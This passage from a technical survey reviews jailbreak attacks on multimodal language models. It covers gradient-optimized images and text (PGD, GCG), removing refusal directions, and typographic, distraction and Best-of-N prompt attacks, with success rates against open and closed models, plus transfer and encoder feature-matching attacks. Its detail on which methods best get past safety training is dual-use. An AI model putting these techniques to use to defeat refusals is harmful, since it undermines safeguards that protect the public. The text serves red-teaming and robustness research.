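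The bottom row of the table shows the results of a text attack, for direct comparison. MiniGPT-4 turns an image into 32 vectors, so Qi and colleagues optimized a string of 32 tokens with the same loss. This took about twelve times as much computation as optimizing an image and did worse than every perturbed image in all but one case. For violence and crime, it did worse than using no attack at all. The researchers warned that better text optimizers might narrow the gap, and a better one appeared within weeks.

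### How GCG searches for text

Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in July 2023. At each step, GCG computes the gradient as though the string could contain a mixture of every token in the vocabulary. It uses the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement at each position would change the loss, and shortlists the most promising replacements for each position. Because these estimates are rough, GCG runs the model on a random sample of strings made from the shortlists and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. To build a universal string, it sums the losses for several requests, adding a new request each time the string works on all the current ones.

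An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is almost the same as GCG, but at each step it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. In 100 attempts to make Vicuna write an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded 88 times and AutoPrompt 25 times. This confirmed the conjecture about text. It also makes the bottom row of the table above look less conclusive, because Qi and colleagues used AutoPrompt's algorithm.

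### The case for images over text

The argument that images are the easier target has three premises:

1. Pixels are nearly continuous, while tokens are discrete. A small step along the gradient gives a valid image with a slightly lower loss. It doesn't give a valid string.
2. An image offers far more inputs to adjust. Even a small one has 150,528 color values, against 20 or so tokens in a typical GCG string.
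3. Each step costs less. PGD runs the model forward once and backward once, while GCG also has to test hundreds of strings.

If all three hold, then for the same model and loss, optimizing an image should jailbreak the model on more requests than optimizing text, and with less computation. The same reasoning applies to audio, because sound samples are also nearly continuous. An attacker can also optimize audio and text together.

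The second premise is the easiest to exaggerate. Qi and colleagues calculate that there are about 10^362,507 possible images of 224 × 224 pixels, but only 10^128 strings of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. A budget of 16 still leaves about 10^228,600 images. But the number of possible inputs doesn't determine how many of them are useful, or how easily an optimizer can find one. The language model also receives vectors rather than pixels, and in MiniGPT-4 it receives 32 of them, the same number as from 32 tokens of text. The advantage of an image is that each of its vectors can take any value the encoder can produce, while each text vector has to be one of those in the vocabulary. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise.

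### A test on Chameleon

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) compared optimized images with GCG on the 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon. They used 80 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection with its own judge models, and optimized a separate image and a separate string for each. Chameleon gave a harmful answer to 2.5% of the requests without an attack, 63.8% with GCG and 71.3% with optimized images.

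The gap is in the direction the argument predicts, but it is only 6 requests out of 80, which chance could easily produce. The researchers also placed no limit on the changes to the image, so they used gradient steps without the projection. This is fair to the text attack, which had no such limit either, but the result doesn't show what an inconspicuous perturbation could do.

The evidence on cost is clearer. Both methods usually needed about 100 steps. Chameleon turns an image into 1,024 tokens, and GCG adjusted 20 tokens and tested 512 strings at each step. Rando and colleagues count one operation for each token in each pass and assume that a backward operation costs three times as much as a forward one. On those assumptions the totals are:

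| | Optimized image | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens adjusted | 1,024 | 20 |
| Forward passes per step | 1 | 512 |
| Backward passes per step | 1 | 1 |
| Forward operations in 100 steps | 102,400 | 1,024,000 |
| Backward operations in 100 steps | 102,400 | 2,000 |
| Total, in forward operations | 409,600 | 1,030,000 |

The researchers give about 20,000 backward operations for GCG, which looks ten times too high, since 20 tokens times 100 steps is 2,000. The error hardly matters because nearly all of GCG's computation goes into testing strings. Correcting it reduces the computational saving from a factor of about 2.7, which the researchers round to three, to about 2.5.

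The count covers only the tokens that the attacker adjusts, but every pass also has to process the request and the target reply. This omission is bigger than the previous one and has the opposite effect. If the request and reply came to 50 tokens, GCG would process them 512 times at each step, and the image attack would need about an eighth of the compute. The third premise therefore holds comfortably on this model. The evidence that images also succeed more often is much weaker, and it depends on how the researchers dealt with Chameleon's tokenizer.

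### First objection: some models make images discrete too

The first premise fails for a model such as Chameleon, whose codebook leaves PGD without a useful gradient.

Rando and colleagues bypassed the codebook with a "tokenizer shortcut", a small network trained to imitate the choice of codebook entry with a smooth function. They built two versions. The embedding shortcut maps the tokenizer's vector directly to a vector that the language model can read. The one-hot shortcut assigns a probability to each codebook entry and gives the language model a weighted mixture of the corresponding vectors. Both versions let gradients flow from the answer back to the pixels.

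The success rates of 70.0% and 71.3% come from models that were still running with the shortcut. When the researchers took it out and sent the same images through the real codebook, the results were very different:

| Version | With the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| One-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |

A likely reason is that the embedding shortcut lets the optimizer use vectors unlike those of any real token, which the codebook then replaces with ordinary entries. The one-hot version stays closer to real tokens, so this replacement removes less of the attack.

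GCG doesn't involve the image tokenizer, so its 63.8% success rate applies to Chameleon as Meta released it. On that unmodified model, optimized images succeeded on 47.5% of the 80 requests, 13 fewer than GCG's optimized text. The objection therefore holds for success rates on this model, though images still take less compute to optimize.

Later work suggests that the problem lies partly in the method used to get past the codebook. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) uses two other methods. The first ignores the codebook and changes the image to move the tokenizer's vectors as far as possible from their original positions, which tends to change the chosen codebook entries as well. The second, called a straight-through estimator, uses the real codebook when running the model forward but skips it when computing gradients. It measures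 the loss on the real model, so nothing has to be removed afterward.

They tested these attacks on several systems, including UniTok-MLLM, which feeds discrete image tokens to a language model based on LLaMA-2. Its codebook did not protect it from small perturbations. Its average accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell from 66.9% to 10.0% with perturbations of up to 2 steps out of 255, and to 6.4% with up to 4. In a few demonstrations, they also made it produce captions they had chosen, such as an instruction to sell stocks.

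But these are perception attacks, and such captions don't test whether a model will refuse a harmful request. Evidence on jailbreaking a model with a codebook is still limited to Chameleon. Some early-fusion models, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, have no codebook, so they avoid the issue.

### Second objection: the attacker could just remove the refusals

Rando and colleagues also tested a simpler method of removing Chameleon's refusals. They used sample requests to find a direction in the model's internal activations that accounts for refusal, and subtracted it whenever the model ran. With 20 sample requests, this produced harmful answers to 81.3% of the 80 test requests, compared with 72.5% for their best universal image and 50.0% for the best universal string from GCG.

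The image trails the other method by 7 requests out of 80, so the two may be equally effective. Even if they are, the image offers no advantage to an attacker who runs their own copy of the model.

One reply is that white-box attacks measure robustness. Carlini and colleagues say they mostly had no particular attacker in mind and wanted to find the worst behavior that any input could cause. They compare this to testing a self-driving car in the worst possible conditions, even if nobody would deliberately make it crash. Removing refusals can't serve this purpose, because it changes the model under test. An image that breaks the released model proves that such inputs exist, and the developer can then check whether a defense stops them. Rando and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a defense trained only on text, in this way and found that it also blocked most attack images.

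A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the optimizer was poor, as the puzzles with GPT-2 showed.

The other reply is that an attacker may be able to supply an image to a copy that someone else runs, but can't subtract anything from its activations. This reply is weaker for Chameleon, because a hosted copy would have the codebook and no shortcut, so the relevant success rate is 47.5% at best. The universal image that reached 72.5% was made with the embedding shortcut, and every image made that way for a single request failed once the shortcut was removed. The universal image is therefore probably useless against a hosted copy, which is the only case where an attacker would need it. The images also failed on the larger version of Chameleon, so an attacker would need the weights of the right model.

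### Results on current open-weight models

Researchers still run many white-box jailbreaks on models from 2023. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) used LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP as its open models. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* that a new image perturbation method nearly doubled the number of harmful responses, but the test model named in the article is BLIP-2, also from 2023. Results like these confirm that PGD works on models with light safety training, but give little idea of how well it would work on models trained harder to refuse.

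Newer models vary widely in how well they resist perception attacks. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack meant to make small open models identify one object as another, such as a tank as an ambulance. The attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B with larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision with any budget. Phi-3.5-Vision may be more robust, or the attack may be poorly suited to it. A larger budget normally helps an attacker, so the flat rate gives some reason to suspect the second explanation.

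*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) optimized jailbreak images on Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout, two recent open-weight models with very different encoders. An attack on Qwen3-VL took an average of 112 seconds on two GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and the paper describes its success rate as strong. A small laboratory can therefore afford to run white-box attacks on recent models, though the success rate dropped sharply when images optimized on one model were used on another.

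*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent collection of attack examples, tested 1,100 examples of BAP, an attack that combines a perturbed image with a reworded request. *Defense-to-Attack* indicates that the image part uses ordinary PGD. BAP succeeded 22.0% of the time on Gemma-4-26B and 39.8% on Qwen3.6-27B, according to an automated judge.

Most of this test is not white-box in the sense used here, although the researchers call it that. They made the attacks on six models and then ran the same 1,100 attacks on every model. Gemma-4-26B was not among the six, so none of the images it received were optimized using its own gradients. Qwen3.6-27B was among them, but only about a sixth of the BAP attacks in the full collection were made on it. Both figures therefore mostly measure the effect of images optimized on other models, and a true white-box attack might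 do considerably better.

The figures also don't separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the reworded request. That would require a control with the same words and an unperturbed image. The wording could account for much of the success, since attacks without any perturbation did far better in the same tests. One such attack, which hides the request in an image as text, succeeded 96.1% of the time on Gemma-4-26B and 86.1% on Qwen3.6-27B.

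## Jailbreaking by prompt when only the answers are visible

An attacker with black-box access can't compute gradients through the model, but can rephrase a refused request and try again. A model that refuses a request in one form often answers it in another. The most effective forms have changed as developers have trained models to resist older ones.

### Two gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced prompt jailbreaks to two causes, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict. For example, the attacker can ask for an answer that begins with an enthusiastic phrase. Training favors following this instruction because it is harmless in itself,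 and a refusal is unlikely to follow an enthusiastic opening. Gradient attacks that aim for an agreeable first sentence exploit the same tendency, but here the attacker asks for that sentence in the prompt.

Part of the conflict comes from the training method. The training objective for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 inherited, penalized the model for moving too far from what it had learned before. Refusals therefore compete with the model's earlier behavior even during safety training.

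The other cause is mismatched generalization. A language model learns from a much wider range of text than its safety training includes, so it acquires abilities that the safety training does not cover. GPT-4, for instance, could follow requests written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few or no such strings.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompt methods, including controls, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety tests and labeled the answers by hand.

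| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Asking for an enthusiastic opening | 22% | 0% |
| Control: asking for a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Ruling out the usual refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Several methods combined | 94% | 81% |

The controls support the idea of competing objectives, though the numbers are small. Replacing the enthusiastic opening with a neutral greeting cut the number of successful requests on GPT-4 from 7 to 2, which chance could explain. Reversing the rules about refusal phrases cut it from 8 to 0, which is less likely to be due to chance.

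In the tests of mismatched generalization, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read Base64, so it gave a harmful answer to only 3% of the encoded requests and an unclear one to 91%. The more capable GPT-4 was more vulnerable. Gallivanone and colleagues found something similar in 2026 when they translated the text of their attacks. Translating it into Turkish raised the success rate on Gemma-4-26B from 45.7% to 57.6%, but lowered it on DeepSeek-VL2 from 60.4% to 14.1%. They conclude that translation helps an attacker only while the model still understands the request, although DeepSeek-VL2 may also refuse unfamiliar input by default.

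Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect either company's safety training, so their evidence for both causes is indirect. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success, however poor. They concluded that making models larger won't fix the problem by itself, because each new ability gives attackers another way to phrase a request. Later results have mostly supported this conclusion.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play prompt failed. The model even refused a harmless request framed as role play. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other methods worked. Combinations of methods were especially effective. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests this is because a model may have learned to resist each technique separately without ever encountering them together.

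### Requests that pass as pictures

If safety training covers mostly text, it may not extend to images. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applied the two causes to multimodal models early on. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes typographic attacks, which put the request into an image as readable text, as a practical case of mismatched generalization.

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) developed one of the first such jailbreaks. They reworded a harmful question as a fill-in task, wrote the task in an image, and added neutral text asking the model to complete it. They tested 500 questions on six open models, judged the answers by hand, and counted a question as answered if any of five tries succeeded. The average success rate was 44.8% for plain text and 82.5% for the images.

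The gain was larger for models with more safety training. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had carefully trained to refuse harmful requests, went from 23.8% to 82.6%. A version built on an early Vicuna model went only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because it already rarely refused.

To separate the effect of the picture from that of the rewording, the researchers sent 50 questions in several forms:

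| What the model receives | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question as text | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Original question in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Fill-in task, entirely as text | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Fill-in task in an image, with neutral text | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Writing the original question in an image made jailbreaking more successful on one model and less successful on the other two. The attack needed both the image and the fill-in task, so it seems to draw on both of Wei and colleagues' causes. The comparison is unreliable for CogVLM, which often failed to understand requests without an image. Its low jailbreak rates on text-only requests therefore don't mean it refused them.

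Gong and colleagues also compared the vectors that harmful and harmless requests produced in the last layer of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The vectors formed clearly separate groups when the requests were given as text, but the groups overlapped when the same requests were given as images. The models could evidently read the words in the images, since they answered the requests, but the difference that normally accompanies a refusal had mostly disappeared.

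*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) leaves the question in the text but moves its key phrase into an image. Each of its 1,680 questions has three images: a generated picture of the key phrase, the phrase written out, and both together. On the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the average success rate was 41.0% for text alone, 45.4% with the generated picture and 71.5% with the written phrase.

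Those averages include topics such as legal and health advice, where the model answered most questions anyway. In the eight topics with clearer harm, such as fraud and malware, the averages are about 11% for text, 16% with the generated picture and 55% with the written phrase. The generated pictures may have done badly because they were unclear. In *Dressed in Authority*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) remade the benchmark's pictures with a stronger image generator, and about 70% still failed to convey the intended meaning, according to GPT-4.1.

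Evidence from newer models is more mixed. The ten models that Li and colleagues tested usually refused to act on harmful text in an image, so simple typography no longer works reliably. Still, adding a harmful picture to a harmful written request lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%. In about half of the requests it newly answered, the model mentioned the picture before complying. But *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports that one image manipulation made four hosted models refuse more often and made an open model, Pixtral-12B, refuse 33 percentage points less often.

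### Splitting, disguising and distracting

As models improved at recognizing a harmful request written plainly in an image, attackers began to hide it better. Many of their methods adapt older text attacks. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of reframing a written request, including role play, nested fictional stories and disguising the request as a programming task. Each presents harmful material as part of a legitimate activity. *Dressed in Authority* does this visually, by placing a photograph and a softened request in the layout of an official document or a scientific journal. The attack assumes that models have learned to associate such layouts with trustworthy content. The paper shows that LLaVA's attention concentrates on logos and headers, but attention alone doesn't establish that the model trusts them.

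Other attacks split the request between text and image so that neither part looks harmful by itself. Multi-Modal Linkage (MML) puts a disguised version of the request in an image and uses the text to explain how to recover it, presenting the task as a game. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) describes related methods that use visual ciphers, substituted objects and picture riddles. In all of these attacks, the model itself reconstructs the forbidden request. Only a fairly capable model can do that, so the attacks exploit the model's capabilities, as mismatched generalization predicts.

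Distracting compositions surround the request with unrelated material. *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (2025) introduced CS-DJ, which divides a request into milder questions, writes each in its own image, and combines these images with unrelated photographs. The rationale is that an image devoted to one harmful topic is easy to recognize.

In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the photographs with images of unrelated written questions. On 750 harmful requests, this version succeeded 44% to 64% of the time across six models, 1 to 14 percentage points more often than CS-DJ. They then tested the attack on open models, removing one component at a time. It worked less well when all the questions were given as ordinary text, failed consistently when the harmful request was left whole,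 and was ineffective without the unrelated questions. These failures are good evidence that recent models detect a harmful request in an image when nothing obscures it. The experiments don't establish why unrelated material helps. The researchers compare it to overloading a person's attention, but a simpler explanation is that safety training included few inputs of this kind.

An attacker can also have another language model do the rewording. IDEATOR, one of the attacks in Gallivanone and colleagues' collection, uses an open model with its refusals removed. This model writes a message to the target and a description for an image generator, then refines both over several turns. Even simple automation can help. When Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten versions of the neutral text in their attack, the attack's success rate on 50 requests about illegal activity rose from 82% to 100%.

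### Trying thousands of random variations

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N, a method in which a program makes random changes to a request, sends each version, and stops when a judge model marks an answer as harmful. The method requires no inventive wording. For text, the changes include scrambled letters and random capitals. For images, the program writes the request in varying fonts, sizes, colors and positions. For audio, it changes features such as speed, pitch and background noise.

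The researchers used 159 harmful requests and tried up to 10,000 versions of each in text and up to 7,200 in images or audio. They checked the flagged answers by hand and counted even partial information as a success.

| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not supported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

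Asked once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 0.6% of the requests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none.

Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model tested with both, which counts against the idea that images are always the weaker point. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the program scrambled letters in text prompts but not in images. Audio attacks succeeded more often than text attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

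Best-of-N works partly because a chatbot chooses its words with some randomness. A version of a request that had succeeded once produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when it was sent again. But with 500 tries in text, randomly changing the request succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as resending the original.

The success rate rises slowly and regularly with the number of tries, N. Hughes and colleagues describe the relationship with a power law:

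−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ from model to model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. Those two points give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so every tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −log(ASR). On the same curve, the success rate is 62% after 1,000 tries and would be 88% after 100,000. Using only the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

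The slow rise makes sense if some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of the requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other half on 0.1%. The overall success rate is then about 33% after 10 tries, 55% after 100 and 82% after 1,000. Once the easy requests have succeeded, nearly all of the later gains come from the hard ones. With a suitable spread of difficulties, the overall rate follows a curve close to a power law.

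Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the relationship between attack success and the number of tries, N, is not exactly a power law. In his model, the exponent b grows slowly with N, so failures decline faster than the original formula predicts. He fitted this model to results from up to 100 tries and used it to predict results for 10,000. It is also consistent with the earlier paper, whose forecasts were too low for the chatbots with the highest final attack success rates. However, Biroli tested only small open language models without images, and mostly added noise to their internal vectors, which a black-box attacker can't do. His results are a reason to distrust long extrapolations from the original formula, but they don't measure how current chatbots behave.

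### Five attacks on six closed models

*PHANTOM*, Gallivanone and colleagues' collection from June 2026, contains 47,524 attack examples based on 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories. The researchers chose 1,100 examples for each of five attacks, 20 per subcategory, and sent them to six closed models:

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
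|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ (distracting composition) | 78.8% | 83.2% | 77.8% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 66.2% |
| FC-Attack (flowchart) | 61.0% | 71.4% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 67.5% | 37.0% |
| MML (disguised text in an image) | 76.0% | 84.6% | 56.2% | 2.8% | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| IDEATOR (attacking language model) | 30.5% | 37.8% | 8.8% | 32.5% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| BAP (perturbed image and reworded request) | 15.9% | 49.1% | 7.9% | 43.6% | 38.7% | 38.4% |

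CS-DJ succeeded at least 66% of the time on every model. The three attacks that write the request in an image (CS-DJ, FC-Attack and MML) usually did better than the other two.

The researchers picked attacks that had already proved effective and left out others, including FigStep, after a trial on one open model. The results therefore indicate how well some of the best available attacks work rather than how well a typical prompt jailbreak does.

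A single automated judge scored every response, and no human checked its decisions. Gallivanone and colleagues warn that recent models seldom comply fully, and more often include some harmful content in a longer, otherwise harmless answer. A model that usually tries to help will therefore score worse than one that says little. They think this partly explains the high attack success rates for the GPT models. They also counted empty replies, which probably came from content filters, as failed attacks. Claude models returned these more often than the others.

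FC-Attack uses an open model without refusals to write out the steps of a harmful activity, puts those steps in a flowchart, and asks the closed model to expand on them. Some of the harmful content in the closed model's answer may therefore have come from the attacker. A better test of the danger would measure how much the closed model added.

MML's results are the most uneven. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, its average of 43.4% combines rates below 1% for privacy violations and crime with about 94% for topics such as medical and financial advice. Gemini may have a filter that covers only some topics, or the judge may label advice harmful too often.

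The drop from 56.2% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.8% on Opus 4.7 suggests that a developer can block a known attack. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though. With 20 examples per subcategory, only certain percentages are possible for each category, and the MML percentages for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini aren't among them, so those models must have received a somewhat different set of examples. That difference is unlikely to account for such a large drop, but the results don't show whether Anthropic changed the model's training or added a filter.

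Either way, the protection was narrow. Opus 4.7 still gave harmful answers to 74.8% of the CS-DJ examples, and MML's success rate rose back to 14.6% on Opus 4.8. The newer model was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.6 to BAP and IDEATOR. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 against all five attacks.

BAP's results of 8% to 49% don't establish how perturbations compare with prompts, because the researchers still used gradients to optimize the photographs on open models and never tested the same wording with unaltered photographs.

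### How far the case for prompts holds

The argument for prompts as a black-box attacker's best choice is that they require few resources and no access to the model's weights. They also work through meaning, so a prompt that succeeds on one capable model should succeed on others, while a perturbation depends on the internal numbers of the model used to compute it. If all of this is right, an attacker who sees only answers should gain more from improving a prompt than from optimizing an image on another model.

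The claim about weights is well supported. Every attack in the *PHANTOM* table reached closed models through their ordinary developer interfaces, as did Best-of-N. Several attacks use an open model to write or divide requests, but the attacker only has to run that model, without computing gradients through it. Some black-box tests give the attacker more control than a chatbot user has. For example, Hughes and colleagues switched off an optional safety filter in Gemini, as any developer using its developer interface could.

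The effort required varies more. Gong and colleagues' attack worked on LLaVA for 82% of their 50 test questions with one try each. Best-of-N with 100 tries cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded on about half of the requests. Going from 41% to 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 100 times as many tries, and the extra tries also make the attacker easier to notice. Combining methods can reduce the number of tries. When Hughes and colleagues added a long series of sample conversations in which an assistant complies, they needed 274 tries instead of about 6,000 to reach 74% on the same model.

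Attacks that rely on meaning only sometimes carry over from one model to another. CS-DJ succeeded on 66% to 83% of requests on the six closed models, but on only 6% for LLaVA-1.6, an older open model that probably couldn't make sense of the composition. (*PHANTOM* labels the models that the researchers ran themselves "white-box", even for attacks like CS-DJ that use no gradients.) MML's success rate ranged from 2.8% to 84.6% on closed models alone. A prompt carries over if the new model can understand it and the model's developer hasn't already guarded against that pattern.

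Even if all three claims held completely, they wouldn't prove that prompts succeed more often than perturbations. That takes a direct comparison. Gong and colleagues made one on the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, using 150 requests that had all failed as plain text:

| Attack | Illegal activity | Hate speech | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, optimized text | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Qi and colleagues' universal image | 30% | 6% | 10% |
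| FigStep | 82% | 38% | 86% |
| FigStep, hidden in a perturbed image | 80% | 38% | 80% |

FigStep did far better than the two gradient attacks, GCG and the universal image, even though both had access to the model's weights. GCG needed about 128,000 queries. The comparison somewhat favors FigStep, because GCG ran with default settings and the universal image was not optimized for any of these requests. A stronger optimizer might narrow the gap.

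The last row combines both methods. The researchers started with an image of random noise and altered it until the encoder produced nearly the same vectors as it did for the readable text. This perturbation hid the request from human readers, but the attack worked almost as well as the original. The model still answered mainly because of the prompt's meaning.

There is no equally direct comparison for the closed models in *PHANTOM*. Of the five attacks in the table, CS-DJ worked best on five of the six models, and MML was slightly better on GPT-5.5. Blocking MML on Opus 4.7 therefore makes little difference to an attacker willing to try a second method.

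## Attacking closed models with perturbed images

An attacker who can't compute gradients through a closed model has two alternatives. In a transfer attack, they optimize an image on surrogate models, whose gradients they can compute, and then use it on the target. In a query-based attack, they send the target many variants of an image and estimate the gradient from its outputs. Transfer attacks now work well for making closed models misdescribe an image, but the evidence that they can jailbreak these models is weak. Query-based attacks need outputs that many chatbots don't provide.

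### Jailbreak images rarely transfer

In 2024 there were good reasons to expect jailbreak images to transfer between models. Perturbations computed on one image classifier often fool another, and text strings that Zou and colleagues had optimized on open models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreak images transfer, using more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Most belonged to Prismatic, a family of adapter-based models with different combinations of encoder, language model and training data.

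They looked for universal attacks, optimizing each image to make harmful answers to many requests more likely. When they attacked several models at once, they added up the losses:

L(x) = −Σ log p(harmful answer | request, x), summed over all requests and all attacked models

The researchers described no perturbation budget, so the image could change freely. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and how useful each answer was, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0% to 100%. The resulting percentages are therefore not attack success rates.

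The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. These results held whether the image started as noise or as a photograph, and for every set of requests the researchers used.

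Attacks on image classifiers often transfer better when they are optimized on several surrogate models, so the researchers also optimized images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, including on requests it was not optimized for, but failed on every model outside the group. Optimizing against eight models took about as many steps as optimizing against one.

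They then tried targets that were nearly identical to the attacked model:

| How the target differs from the attacked model | Rating without the attack | Rating with the transferred image |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | about 15% | about 87.5% |
| Same starting weights, extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model, trained for three passes over the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
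| Same starting weights, connector trained first | not stated | no transfer |

The last row concerns the training of adapter-based models. Many developers train the connector alone and then train it together with the language model, while others do everything in one stage. An image optimized on a one-stage model failed on a two-stage model that started from the same weights. In the two-stage model, the connector had already changed by the time the language model began to adapt. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how image vectors enter the language model probably matters a great deal for transfer.

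Images transferred strongly only when they were optimized on many models similar to the target. The researchers took nine models that differed in one detail of training, chose one as the target, and optimized an image on one, two or all eight of the others as surrogates. Transfer improved as the number of surrogates increased, and with all eight the rating came close to the maximum. The exception was again the two-stage model, which resisted even with eight surrogates.

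An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed model. The results are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes and hosts an open-weight model, since the attacker can at least download the original. Even then, the row on longer training suggests that an image made on the original model loses much of its effect as the company trains further.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated optimizers, and their models are now more than two years old.

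### Why an image can fit eight models and fail on a ninth

The linear toy model used earlier to explain white-box attacks also helps explain this. It had 2.4 million color values, and changing each by 4 steps in the right direction raised its score by 9.6. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but only a share *a* of them have the same sign as in the first model. Where the signs agree, the perturbation raises the second score, and where they disagree, it lowers it. The total change is

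9.6 × (2a − 1)

If both models start with a score of −3, the second model gives the target reply with these probabilities:

| Share of weights with the same sign | Change in score | Probability of the target reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.6 | 99.9% |
| 75% | 4.8 | 86% |
| 55% | 0.96 | 12% |
| 50% | 0 | 4.7%, as without an attack |

When two models share 50% of their gradient signs, they are unrelated, and the perturbation affects the second model no more than random noise would. Closely related models share more signs, so more of the attack carries over.

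The toy model also suggests why optimizing an image on an ensemble may not help it transfer to other models. Suppose an attacker optimizes one image on eight unrelated toy models, moving each color value in the direction that raises the score on most of them. Each of the eight scores still rises by about 2.6, but the score of a ninth unrelated model hardly changes. One image can combine eight separate attacks, so the optimization can succeed without finding a weakness that all the models share.

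Schaeffer and colleagues offer a similar explanation, conjecturing that an image gives the optimizer so much freedom that it finds a solution that works only on the attacked models, and that adding more surrogates won't constrain it enough. The conjecture fits their finding that eight models were as quick to attack as one, but they didn't test it directly. A test would restrict the image in various ways and measure whether transfer improves.

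### Matching an encoder's features

A different line of research has had much more success with closed models. The attacker chooses a target picture, such as one of a bicycle, rather than a target reply, and perturbs a photograph of a dog until public encoders produce similar vectors for the two images. If the closed model's encoder also produces similar vectors for them, the chatbot will describe a bicycle.

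For one encoder E, a photograph x and a target picture t, the basic loss is

L(δ) = 1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(t)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they are aligned and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers per input, (4, −3) for the dog and (3, 4) for the bicycle. The cosine is (4 × 3 − 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0, so the loss is 1. If the perturbation moves the dog's vector to (4, 3), the cosine becomes 24/25 = 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04.

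An attacker who uses several encoders averages the cosine similarities. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, use this average as the main part of their loss. The attacker computes the perturbation with ordinary PGD or a close variant, without needing a language model or a harmful request.

Shared encoders help an attacker because a perturbation that works on one copy should work on another. Providers of closed models seldom disclose which encoder they use, so an attacker can't count on an exact match. However, encoders trained separately on pictures and captions learn much the same distinctions, since they all have to distinguish between things like dogs and bicycles. Their vectors aren't interchangeable, but if several encoders represent a perturbed image as a bicycle, the perturbation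 probably contains some pattern that others also associate with bicycles.

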